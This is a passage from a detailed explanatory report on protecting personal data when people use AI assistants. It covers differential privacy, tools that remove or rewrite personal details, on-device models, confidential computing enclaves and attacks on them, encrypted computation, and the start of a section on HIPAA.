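Differential privacy probably does not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the data and much of the design of the older Gemma 2. But a method that stops a model learning anything found in only one place can be expected to reduce its factual knowledge, and an assistant that answers questions about rare diseases needs some of that knowledge.

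### One user, many sequences

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, their announcement of the model, that it essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single training sequence but may well know one that occurs in many. This is reasonable for web pages, since a fact on many pages is usually public, but less so for chats, where one person may repeat a private fact for years.

The inequality shows how quickly the protection weakens. If a user's patient number appears in k sequences, removing all of them takes k steps, and each step multiplies the limit by e^ε. The total factor is e^(kε), and the δ terms add up as well. With VaultGemma's values and the same one-in-a-billion starting chance, the limits are:

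| Sequences containing the number | e^(kε) | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 133 million |
| 2 | 55 | 1 in 18 million |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 | 485 million | About 1 in 2 |

These are upper limits, and the experiments suggest the real risk would be far lower. But the guarantee is no longer useful at ten sequences, or about 36,000 characters, which a regular user could easily fill. Even for web pages, Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

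The remedy is to define D and D′ so that they differ by everything one user contributed. Sinha and McKenna recommend this user-level protection where developers can tell which user each piece of data came from, as a provider can with chats linked to accounts. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) work on ways to apply it when adapting a large model. User-level protection is harder to achieve because the training method has to hide the effect of a user's whole history instead of a single passage.

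User-level protection covers each account, not the person being discussed. If an employee, her husband and her manager each discuss her depression with an assistant, the provider treats them as three separate users. The guarantee applies to each user's history separately, even though all three contain her diagnosis.

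## Removing personal details before sending

A provider cannot store, leak or train on a detail it never receives. Data minimisation, applied to a prompt, means sending only the information the task needs. This protects against breaches, human reviewers and later policy changes, but it works only if someone notices which details to remove and the assistant can answer without them.

### The sick-leave letter, before and after

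Suppose the employee types this request, with her letter pasted below it. The names and numbers are fictional.

> Write a short email to my manager, Daniel Reed, asking for sick leave for the dates in this letter. Mention that I'll miss the sales meeting in Leeds.
>
> Re: Maria Keller, 14 Mill Lane, Norwich. Tel. 01632 960142. Patient no. 482913057. Ms Keller, an employee of Harlow Foods, is under my care for depression. She will be unfit for work from 5 to 18 October 2026. Dr Anna Shah

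The message contains ten personal details. The email needs only the two names, the dates and the city, so she can delete the other six: her address, phone number, patient number, employer, diagnosis and doctor. Placeholders can stand in for the names, and the assistant can write the draft with a vaguer date and place:

> Write a short email from [NAME1] to my manager, [NAME2], asking for sick leave for two weeks in October. Mention that I'll miss the sales meeting in another city.

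A program on her device keeps a list of what each placeholder or vaguer phrase stands for. When the draft comes back, the program puts back "Maria Keller", "Daniel Reed", "from 5 to 18 October" and "Leeds". This works only if the assistant repeats the placeholders and phrases unchanged. If it turns "two weeks in October" into "a fortnight", the program finds nothing to replace, and she has to restore the dates herself.

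Each person also needs their own placeholder, used throughout, or "Maria Keller" and "Ms Keller" may look like two people. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of its tool that masked a name written as first name and last name but missed the same name when a comma separated the two.

The provider can still tell from her account who is asking for sick leave, but it no longer learns why. For a request this short, she could type the second version herself. Software is more useful for a long contract or email thread, where she might overlook a phone number on page 12.

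### How software finds personal details

| Method | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Searches for text with a fixed shape, such as an email address or a 16-digit card number | Names, diagnoses and numbers in an unusual format |
| Named-entity recognition | A small model labels the names of people, places and organisations | Details that are not names, such as an illness |
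| Language models | A larger model reads the whole text, with instructions on what to look for | Different details on different runs |

Patterns work very well on some personal details. In a benchmark from *GLiNER Guard* (2026), they scored 100% on email addresses and 95.5% on bank cards. Names and usernames depend more on context. For example, a pattern cannot distinguish a colleague named "Rose" from the flower.

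Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used free tool, combines pattern matching with named-entity recognition. Its recall, the share of personal details it finds, varies widely across tests. Zhou and colleagues ran it on 240 samples from a public dataset and it found 68% of the details, compared with 88% for GPT-4o and 63% for Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive details, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio also found just 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. *PIIBench* (2026) reports a recall of 13%, but that test counted a detail as found only if Presidio marked exactly the right words and labeled them correctly. A tool that hid only "Maria" in "Maria Keller" would get no credit.

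False alarms are a problem too. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio found about three quarters of the personal details in maths tutoring transcripts, but only about a quarter of the items it flagged were personal. It often wrongly flagged numbers in the exercises as identifiers. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors more fairly by setting them all to the same false-alarm rate, 0.1% on 100,000 real WildChat conversations, before measuring recall. The paper's own detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons.

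OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a detector with 1.5 billion parameters. An evaluation on 32 datasets, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), found that it did best on artificial, neatly structured records and that GPT-4o outperformed it on medical, legal and financial text. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured the filter's recall at 63% on 100 artificial examples and found that it most often missed non-English addresses. It could therefore miss more in a Polish clinic letter than in a neatly structured English record.

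### Why one miss is likely

Even a very good detector will often miss something in a message with many details. If it finds each detail with probability r, and its successes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of n details is:

P(at least one miss) = 1 − rⁿ

The clinic request has ten personal details. A detector with 95% recall has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of missing at least one of them. With the 88% recall that GPT-4o achieved in the Rescriber test, the chance is 72%. Reducing it to 5% would require a recall of about 99.5%.

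Misses tend to occur together in the same messages rather than independently, because a detector that fails on one foreign address will probably fail on the next. As a result, fewer messages contain a miss than the formula predicts, but those that do are more likely to contain several. The harm also depends on which detail the tool misses. Missing "Leeds" does the employee little harm, whereas missing her patient number gives the provider a direct identifier alongside whatever else is left in the letter.

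### Tools that edit or rewrite the message

Rescriber is a Chrome extension that highlights personal details in a ChatGPT message before the user sends it. The user can replace each one with a placeholder or ask for a vaguer phrase, and the extension restores the original words in the reply. Zhou and colleagues had 12 people try two versions, one using Llama 3 8B and the other GPT-4o. They included the GPT-4o version only as a benchmark, because it sends the text to OpenAI for checking before the details are removed.

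Participants were satisfied with the reply in 84% of their attempts. They removed an average of 8.0 details with the GPT-4o version and 4.1 with the Llama version, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. With only twelve participants, the study could not rule out a moderate difference. Still, users evidently cannot judge a tool well by how protected they feel, because they don't see the details it misses.

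In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), a trusted local model reads the user's message and writes a new prompt without the private details. A stronger remote model answers that prompt, and the local model combines the answer with the original message. The researchers collected 901 real WildChat messages containing personal details and kept 237 for testing.

| Set-up | Replies judged at least as good as the original | Private details sent |
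|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with the full message | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini with the details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | None, if it runs locally |
| PAPILLON with both models | 85.5% | 7.5% |

On these messages, the small model running on the user's own computer gave better replies with the full message than GPT-4o mini did with the details blanked out. PAPILLON improved on the small model by four percentage points, or about nine messages. That lead is uncertain because another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched those of human raters in only about two thirds of the 50 pairs checked. Blanked-out messages necessarily scored zero for leakage, because Li and colleagues took their list of private details from what the blanking had removed.

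Rewriting a prompt to remove personal details can also change the task. In one case, the user wanted an email rewritten, but PAPILLON's local model sent the remote model a question about cheap transport.

Alongside their audit of ChatGPT's memory, Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that rewrites a question so that it no longer seems to be about the user. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94% of the rewritten questions prevented attribution. That figure comes from about 36 questions, and GPT-4o judged only whether each new version pointed to the user less than the original did. The researchers themselves judged that 87% of the rewritten questions remained as useful as the originals, or 91% with a second method.

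A question with the personal details removed can still reveal the user's situation. ChatGPT sometimes infers facts about users from their requests, and a general question about quitting cannabis could suggest that the user smokes it. Removing the details would protect the user better against a stranger who saw the question without the account name.

Some tools use realistic stand-ins instead of placeholders, so that the text still reads naturally. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports no leaks in its own set of 1,124 queries, but a tool usually does better on its makers' examples than on other people's messages. Stand-ins are safe for most names, because an email to "Laura Becker" needs the same wording as one to "Maria Keller", but they are much riskier for facts. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, studied 384 prompts with five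 sensitive statements each and used a separate model to score the answers. When users wanted the assistant to carry out a specific task, deleting health details barely changed the score, but replacing them with invented ones lowered it by about 14 points because the assistant treated the invented illness as real.

When users wanted a sympathetic conversation, however, an invented health detail worked slightly better than none, because the assistant still had something to respond to. The difference was much smaller than in the opposite case.

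Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Veilmind-4B, to decide whether to keep, delete or replace each statement in a prompt. In a test on 200 prompts, its quality-first setting produced answers at least as good as the originals 86.8% of the time. Its privacy-first setting still left in 40.5% of the sensitive statements. That figure is not directly comparable with PAPILLON's 7.5%, because Liu and colleagues counted any clause that revealed something personal, whereas Li and colleagues focused on explicit details such as names and companies.

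*PromptGraph* (2026) takes account of the links between details. It looks for the set S of details to mask that gives the highest value of:

F(S) = R(S) − λL(S)

R(S) is the total sensitivity of the masked details, L(S) is the total strength of the links that masking breaks, and λ sets how much those links matter. A medicine and the illness it treats would have a strong link. Each broken link counts only once, so after the program has masked the medicine, masking the illness too adds a smaller penalty. With λ = 0, the program would ignore the links and mask every detail with a positive sensitivity score.

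### Replacing words at random

All these tools depend on identifying the sensitive details. Methods based on differential privacy can avoid this by changing words at random throughout the message. In a common version, the software represents each word as a point, with words of similar meaning close together. It moves the point by a random amount and sends the word nearest to the new position. "Depression" might become "anxiety", "sadness" or even "recession". Several words could have produced the one sent, so the provider cannot be sure which the user typed.

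Replacing words to hide personal details often produces text that reads badly, because the software chooses each replacement without considering grammar or the neighbouring words. If each word had an 80% chance of staying the same, a 20-word request would arrive unchanged only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). Losing the "not" from "I must not take ibuprofen" would reverse its meaning. Reviewing earlier work, Liu and colleagues conclude that such replacements often make prompts unintelligible to the model.

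Less noise makes the text clearer but weakens the guarantee. The limits also add up across words, as they do when a patient number appears in several training sequences, so a full-page letter would need more noise per word than a single sentence for the same overall protection.

### When the identifying details are the medical ones

The facts a doctor would ask for first about a health question can also identify the patient. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of medical advice from language models, includes a Reddit post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms ache when she sneezes. The post doesn't name her, but it gives her height and weight and says that she used to smoke and doesn't drink. A doctor might want all of these facts.

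*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this conflict with de-identified records from a hospital emergency department. The researchers added fictional personal details, such as employers and addresses, to the records. A local model handled each case and could consult three remote "specialists", all versions of GPT-5.6 Luna. Two of the specialists asked for personal background. The models had to predict the diagnosis, whether the hospital would send the patient home, and whether an admitted patient would have a procedure. Another model then extracted facts like age, sex and symptoms from the messages sent out, and the researchers counted how many of 205,504 registered patients matched those facts.

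| Set-up, with Gemma 4 12B as the local model | Correct predictions | Cases in which a personal detail was sent | Patients narrowed to ten or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model sees the full record | 62.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Local model with instructions to protect privacy | 56.4% | 94.3% | 92% |
| PAPILLON | 52.6% | 21.2% | 8% |
| PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% |

The last column combines the facts sent over all of a patient's visits. Under the plain privacy instructions, the facts sent in a single visit narrowed the patient down to ten or fewer people 48% of the time, so much of the risk came from repeated visits. PAPILLON hid most of the explicit details but lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy. With a weaker local model, it sent a personal detail in 80% of cases.

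PrivMeSA's local model learned by trial and error, with rewards for making correct predictions, withholding personal details and keeping descriptions general enough to match many patients. In one case, the model with plain instructions described an 81-year-old woman who was short of breath in so much detail that only two registered patients matched. PrivMeSA called her an older adult and refused to give her work history. Its description matched 22,799 patients, and it still got both tasks shown right.

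The three-point loss of accuracy probably understates how much withholding information reduces accuracy, because PrivMeSA had trained on these tasks and the remote model with the full record had not. Training alone raised the local model's accuracy by almost eight points, so a trained system with the full record might have done better than 62.3%. On diagnosis, where medical knowledge matters most, the loss was five points, from 43% to 38%. The privacy test was harsher than most real situations because it assumed an attacker who could search the hospital's own register.

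The conflict between removing personal details and keeping useful information also appears in smaller tools. *From Patient Burdens to User Agency* (2025) describes SafeShare, which edits messages to online doctors and asks the patient to approve the result with one click. In the paper's tests on three sets of medical dialogues, the model that removed personal details most accurately, at 82% to 90%, kept less of the information needed for a diagnosis than a smaller model did.

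### Details that can go at little cost

Many details are unnecessary outside such difficult cases. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the most private version of each message that still produced an acceptable answer. They first tested each detail separately to see whether the answer was still acceptable without it. They then took the most heavily edited version and put details back one step at a time, until a judge model rated the answer as good as the one the original message produced.

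In 315 everyday messages from two public collections, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details and needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6%. Just 5.7% had to stay. The share was much lower for a very small model, which could do without only 19.3%. The results for GPT-5 on one of the collections show which details mattered:

| Detail | Could go entirely | Vaguer version was enough | Had to stay |
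|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 95.9% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Name | 93.6% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Age | 91.1% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Health information | 87.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Date or time | 77.7% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Place | 68.8% | 18.0% | 13.1% |

These figures are probably optimistic. The search stops at the first version that passes, so a judge that sometimes makes mistakes gets many chances to approve a poor answer. The health row covers only 49 details, many of them from messages that weren't requests for medical advice.

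The researchers also tested medical and legal exam questions, where GPT-5 could do without 97.1% of the details. This does not show that patients can leave out their symptoms, because the questions were multiple choice and the researchers kept only those that all nine models had answered correctly five times in a row. A model may have seen a question in training, or it may be able to pick the right answer from the list of options alone, and a patient at home has no such list.

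The search also cannot protect a real user in its current form, because it needs the answer to the full message for comparison. A practical tool has to predict which details are unnecessary, and models are poor at this. For the same collection, GPT-4.1 marked only 3 of 1,190 details for deletion, although the search had found that it could answer without 954 of them. It usually suggested a vaguer phrase for details that could have been deleted.

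People asking a medical question can usually leave out direct identifiers and the names of clinics and doctors. They can replace exact dates with intervals, such as "ten days after I started the tablets", which are often more informative. An adult can usually give an age range, but a parent asking about a baby should give the age in months. Users should normally keep medicines, doses, allergies and relevant illnesses in the question, and should not replace them with invented ones. If the illness is so rare that it could identify the patient, she has to weigh her privacy against the quality of the answer.

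*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that removing words gives users a misplaced sense of safety, because the method cannot withstand a determined attacker and ignores the setting in which people share information. This is a fair criticism of a tool that promises anonymity, since a reader can infer a lot from text without identifiers. The criticism is less persuasive against removing a patient number from a request that doesn't need one, because anyone who steals the chat then has one less way to find the patient.

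### Warnings while typing

Warnings can help because many disclosures are accidents. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' Rescriber study said the highlights drew their attention to details they had not considered sensitive. One woman removed health information and expected a worse reply, but found the new one very similar. Comparing replies this way may teach users more than general advice, because they see what the detail added to their own request.

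This is evidence that people change a message when a tool highlights part of it, but not that they form a lasting habit. Each session lasted about an hour, with a researcher watching. All the participants already had privacy concerns, and 11 of the 12 said they had previously tried to share less. People who have never thought about privacy might ignore the highlights, and so might the participants after a month.

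Education alone is harder to make effective. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li cite research in which people underestimated what models could infer from a message and often chose ineffective remedies, such as paraphrasing it. Someone who rewrites "I have been off work with depression since May" as "Depression has kept me at home since May" still discloses the same information. Advice to "avoid sharing personal information" wouldn't correct that mistake, but an example of what to delete might.

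The detector's accuracy also affects how users behave. If three out of four warnings are wrong, as with Presidio on the maths transcripts, users will probably learn to dismiss them. If a tool misses an obvious detail, they may stop trusting it altogether, as one Rescriber participant did. A tool could leave users with fewer decisions by replacing names, phone numbers and patient numbers automatically, and asking only about details that might affect the answer, such as an illness or a date. A wrongly replaced name would usually do little harm, because the tool would put it back when the reply arrived.

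## Keeping the provider from reading the conversation

An employee can leave out her diagnosis when she asks an AI assistant to write an email requesting sick leave, but she has to include it when she asks about her antidepressants. She needs a different kind of system to keep the provider from reading that question.

Ordinary encryption doesn't keep the provider from reading a conversation, because an ordinary model needs readable text. Encryption protects the question on its way to the server, and providers can also encrypt the copies on their disks. But the server decrypts the question before the model runs, and whoever controls the server can then copy it. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes such messages as "open to inspection or storage". A zero data retention contract forbids the provider from keeping a copy, but the user still has to trust the provider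 to obey it.

A user could keep the provider from reading her conversation by running a model on her own device, or by using a server with a sealed area that its operator cannot see into. In theory, a model could also compute on text that stays encrypted.

### Models on the user's own device

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The employee could download one, disconnect her laptop from the internet, paste in the clinic letter and have the model write her email without any company receiving the text.

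Her laptop's memory limits which models she can run:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits (quantisation) cuts the memory they need to a quarter but makes the answers somewhat worse.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Device that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
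| Gemma 3 1B | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | A recent phone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Gemma 4 12B | 24 GB | 6 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| Qwen-32B | 64 GB | 16 GB | A computer with 32 GB of memory |

The conversation and other programs need memory in addition to the model's weights. Speed is another limit, because the computer has to read nearly all the weights to produce each token. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could get at most 25 tokens a second from a 4-gigabyte model, so a 150-token email would take at least six seconds.

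A small local model is good enough for most drafting. In the PAPILLON study, Llama 3.1 8B on its own did nearly as well as GPT-4o mini did when given the full message. Both models date from 2024, so newer local and hosted models should do better. Small models are also suited to summarizing, because the document supplies the facts, though a long document needs more memory and time.

Health questions are riskier because the model has to supply the facts itself, and small models know less. Gemma 3 1B, for example, got most of the general-knowledge questions in Google's tests wrong. A wrong answer about mixing two medicines could harm the employee more than a contractor reading her question would. She could have a local model remove personal details from her question and send the rest to a stronger remote model, but the remote provider would then read whatever the local model left in.

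The text is also only as safe as the device. The app may save a history that anyone with the unlocked laptop can read, and a backup service may copy that history to the cloud. Malicious software can read the screen. Model files in some older formats can contain hidden code that runs when the user opens them, which is one reason Meta uses a newer format on its own servers.

A feature that seems to run on the device may also use the cloud. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a cloud service that extends on-device features of Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings. Pixel users can find requests to this service in the phone's network logs. A simpler test is to switch off the internet connection and see whether the feature still works.

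### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing processes data inside a protected area of hardware, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that is designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data. WhatsApp uses it in Private Processing, which first handled message summaries and writing help. In May 2026, Meta announced that it would also use Private Processing for Incognito Chat, a private mode for its assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper updated in October 2026, explains how the system works.

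An AMD processor runs the assistant's software in a virtual machine, a computer simulated by software, and encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server never receives. The model runs on an Nvidia graphics chip, which exchanges data with the virtual machine over an encrypted channel. The graphics chip's memory is not encrypted, so Meta relies on the chip's packaging and speed to make tapping it difficult.

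When the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip calculates the measurement, which is a digest of the virtual machine's software. A digest is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.

Before sending a message, the user's phone requests proof of what the server is running, a check called attestation. The phone sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a new public and private key pair, and the security processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the random number and the public key. The signing key is unique to that chip, and AMD certifies it.

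WhatsApp then checks several things on the phone:

- the signature leads back to AMD's master key, which WhatsApp has built into the app
- the report contains the random number the phone has just sent, so it is not an old report
- the public key in the report is the one the server is using for this connection
- the measurement appears in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, and Meta has not revoked it

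If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

The phone and the virtual machine next agree on a secret key without ever sending it. For example, suppose both know the numbers 5 and 23. The phone secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder when 5⁴ is divided by 23, which is 4. The virtual machine secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The phone then divides 10⁴ by 23, the virtual machine divides 4³ by 23, and both get a remainder of 18. An eavesdropper sees only 4 and 10. Real systems use much larger numbers, or points on a curve, so that no one can work backwards to the secrets. The two sides use the resulting key to encrypt the conversation and discard the key afterwards.

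The phone makes this first connection through a relay run by a third company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. For some features, later messages go directly to Meta, which may then see the address but still doesn't see the text.

Finally, the system has no database for messages, and it discards the model's intermediate calculations when each request ends. To continue a conversation, the phone sends the earlier messages again. The drawback is that Meta AI can't use anything from one Incognito Chat in the next.

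Web searches leave the enclave in readable form. If the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity and allows at most five searches per prompt, each of up to 100 characters, which is enough for a sensitive query such as "sertraline and ibuprofen interaction". Users can see these searches and turn them off. Even with searches off, the size and timing of encrypted replies might hint at the topic.

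These protections slow the assistant only slightly. Biderman and colleagues built a similar system on one Nvidia H100 chip and found the added delay negligible for models of about 32 billion parameters or more.

### Four systems and what outsiders can inspect

Attestation proves which software is running, not that the software is harmless. Somebody has to examine it.

| System | What people use it for | What outsiders can examine |
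|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence features too demanding for the device | Runnable programs, and source code for some key parts |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Some Pixel phone features | Digests of the programs, as of November 2025 |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Summaries, writing help and Incognito Chat | Runnable programs, for eligible researchers, but not the models or their instructions |
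| Confer | A general assistant | Source code and a server image that anyone can rebuild |

Confer, from the creator of the Signal messaging app, is the most open. Outsiders can build the server software from the source code in its repository and check that the result has the same measurement as the running server. Confer keeps users' past chats in encrypted form, according to *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*.

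Apple's devices send data only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log, according to Apple's 2024 description. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple also released the source code for the parts that carry out these checks, under a licence that limits its use. In 2026, Apple began running some of the work on Google's servers, with Nvidia and Intel chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the programs for these servers too, but says the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

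Google's system gave outsiders the least to check. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google describes publishing digests of its programs as a first step and promises to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later. Outsiders can use a digest to check whether two programs are identical, but not to learn what either does. The phone doesn't check the hardware's report itself, and instead trusts a key that Google's internal systems release only to servers they have approved. The security firm NCC Group audited the design for Google. In the audit report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that data could still reach outsiders if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it.

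Meta would find it harder to change its software secretly, because it would have to enter the new version in Cloudflare's log. But that log lacks the mathematical structure that would let outsiders prove nobody had altered an earlier entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare.

None of this covers an ordinary chat with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, May 2026) left open whether the companies behind those assistants would follow Meta.

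### Attacks, and how the designers reply

Mistakes in the software around the enclave can defeat its protections. Before Incognito Chat launched, the security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Private Processing, eight of them serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the server loaded some settings after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and the phone's checks would still have passed. Another flaw let anyone who broke into one enclave reuse its old report on a fake server indefinitely, which is why the phone now sends a random number. Meta fixed 16 problems fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

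Attestation itself may have a deeper flaw. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar showed that an attacker can redirect a connection so that the phone checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports these findings and lists WhatsApp's system among those affected.

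Other attacks target the chips. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that whoever controls the server can carry out with software alone. It reroutes the AMD security processor's memory traffic while the server starts, so the chip passes its own tests without switching on key protections. The attacker can then read the virtual machine's memory and forge valid reports. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that recovers data left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used information. WhatsApp and Google rely on the AMD technology that these attacks break, though whether a particular server is vulnerable depends on its chip and updates.

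Physical attacks are cheap. Researchers at KU Leuven extracted protected data with a module costing less than 50 euros. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, uses a device that sits between a memory chip and its slot and costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. It works on newer memory and undermines the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a small board that stops a server's memory from storing new data, so the processor keeps using old data. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports on Intel chips.

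The chipmakers reply that they never promised to stop physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these are out of scope. That is a reasonable position for a company selling chips, but it leaves a gap in the promise that even the provider cannot read a chat, because a provider that owns the data centre has physical access to every server in it.

Meta responds by guarding its data centres, publishing a list of approved chips, and assigning users to servers at random without knowing who they are. The list should stop someone from using a compromised chip at home to impersonate WhatsApp. Random assignment makes it hard to target one person, but it protects frequent users less well from an attacker who will take anyone's chats. If an attacker had tapped one server in 1,000, a user with 500 randomly assigned sessions would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of using a tapped server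 at least once.

Apple has stronger protection against forged reports for its servers at Google. Where a compromised component could expose user data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers, so a forged Intel report alone should not be enough.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and no security certifications, but still adds significant protection. That seems about right, because someone who can read ordinary chats with just an authorised login would have to mount a deliberate attack to read one in an enclave.

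### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the user can unlock. If Enc encrypts a number and Dec decrypts it, the method provides two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, such that:

Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) = a + b

Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) = a × b

Language models mostly multiply and add, so in principle a server could run one on an encrypted question without being able to read it. The difficulty is the number of operations. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so reading the 570-token clinic letter takes about 9 trillion operations. Each encrypted operation takes far more computation than an ordinary one. It also adds a little noise, which the system has to reduce before it builds up and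 corrupts the answer.

Anderson and colleagues judged in 2025 that the best methods for keeping the provider from reading a conversation were too slow for AI "by many orders of magnitude". A reply that normally takes five seconds would take 83 minutes if it were 1,000 times slower, and 58 days if it were a million times slower.

A related method, multi-party computation, splits the data among several companies. To multiply a secret 7 by 3, a user could give one company 100 and another −93. They would return 300 and −279, which add up to 21, and neither would learn the 7. But a language model also has steps that the companies cannot do separately, so they have to keep exchanging messages. They could also recover the secret by combining the numbers they were given. Anderson and colleagues considered this method impractical for AI too.

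### What is lost when nobody can look

A provider that cannot read chats cannot review them for abuse. Christakis and Swire explain that some safeguards still work inside the enclave. The model can refuse a request or suggest a crisis line, and separate programs can check each message and block the reply. Meta's staff never see the refused message, and Meta designed the system so that staff cannot infer the programs' results from the amount of data the programs exchange.

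MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that such automatic checks could prevent misuse without anyone reading users' chats. This is plausible for a single obvious request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, but less so when someone spreads a plan over several days, because an enclave that keeps no record of past conversations cannot compare them. Meta also cannot study the checks' mistakes unless a user chooses to report a chat.

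A provider that can't read conversations also can't warn anyone about threats in them. If Darren Zhou had described his plans to harm a former girlfriend to Incognito Chat instead of ChatGPT, Meta would have had nothing to report to the FBI. Careful criminals can already avoid monitoring by downloading a model, but Zhou didn't take that precaution.

Christakis and Swire also point out that people who sue over harm from a chatbot usually have to show what the company knew or should have known. A company creates evidence against itself by monitoring users closely, and has little to disclose if it cannot read their chats. It might therefore want this design to limit its liability as well as to protect privacy. Courts could still ask whether the company tested its safeguards properly before release.

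If chats are sealed so that the provider can't read them, the police can often still search a suspect's phone, location records and other accounts, and the great majority of users are not planning a crime. The case for sealed chats is strongest for health questions, which people might not ask if they feared someone would read them. It is weaker for an agent that can send messages or spend money, because its mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to the arrangement.

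### Who can still read the text

| Arrangement | Provider | Cloud host | Court | Thief with the unlocked device | Recipient of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Yes | Possibly | Yes, while the provider has a copy | Yes, if the user is logged in | Whatever the output contains |
| Model on the device | No | None involved | Only from the device or its backups | Yes, if the app saves chats | Whatever the output contains |
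| Incognito Chat | Only by defeating the enclave | Only by defeating the enclave | Only from the device, if a copy remains | While the chat is open | Whatever the output contains |
| Confer | Only by defeating the enclave | Only by defeating the enclave | Encrypted text from Confer, readable text from the user's device | Yes, if the user is logged in | Whatever the output contains |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | No | Only from the device | Yes, if the app saves chats | Whatever the output contains |

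The last column is the same for every system because none of them controls what the user does with the answer. If the assistant mentions depression in the email and the employee sends it, her manager will read it, even if the provider can't read the conversation.

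## What the law protects

The law limits what a provider may do with conversations it can read, but the same text can have different protection depending on who holds it and where. Suppose a hospital record contains a patient's name, three blood sugar results and a diabetes prescription. The hospital's AI assistant uses the record to draft a summary of her visit. The patient, who lives in the United States, then downloads the record and uploads it to ChatGPT to ask what the results mean. A patient in Germany does the same with an identical record.

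### The hospital's assistant

HIPAA binds the hospital and also the company that supplies the assistant, because that company handles records on the hospital's behalf. Before the hospital sends any records, the two must sign a contract that sets out what the company may do with them. The company may use the record to draft the visit summary, but generally not to train a model for its other customers, unless the contract lets it de-identify the record first. If a breach exposes the record, the hospital must tell the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach.

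Under HIPAA, the patient has a right to get a copy of her record, usually within 30 days, and can ask the hospital to correct mistakes, but she can't make it delete the record. The hospital doesn't need her consent to use the assistant, because HIPAA lets it use records for treatment, payment and its own operations. She can't sue under HIPAA, but she can complain to the Office for Civil Rights at the US health department, which can fine the hospital or the company. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of residents.

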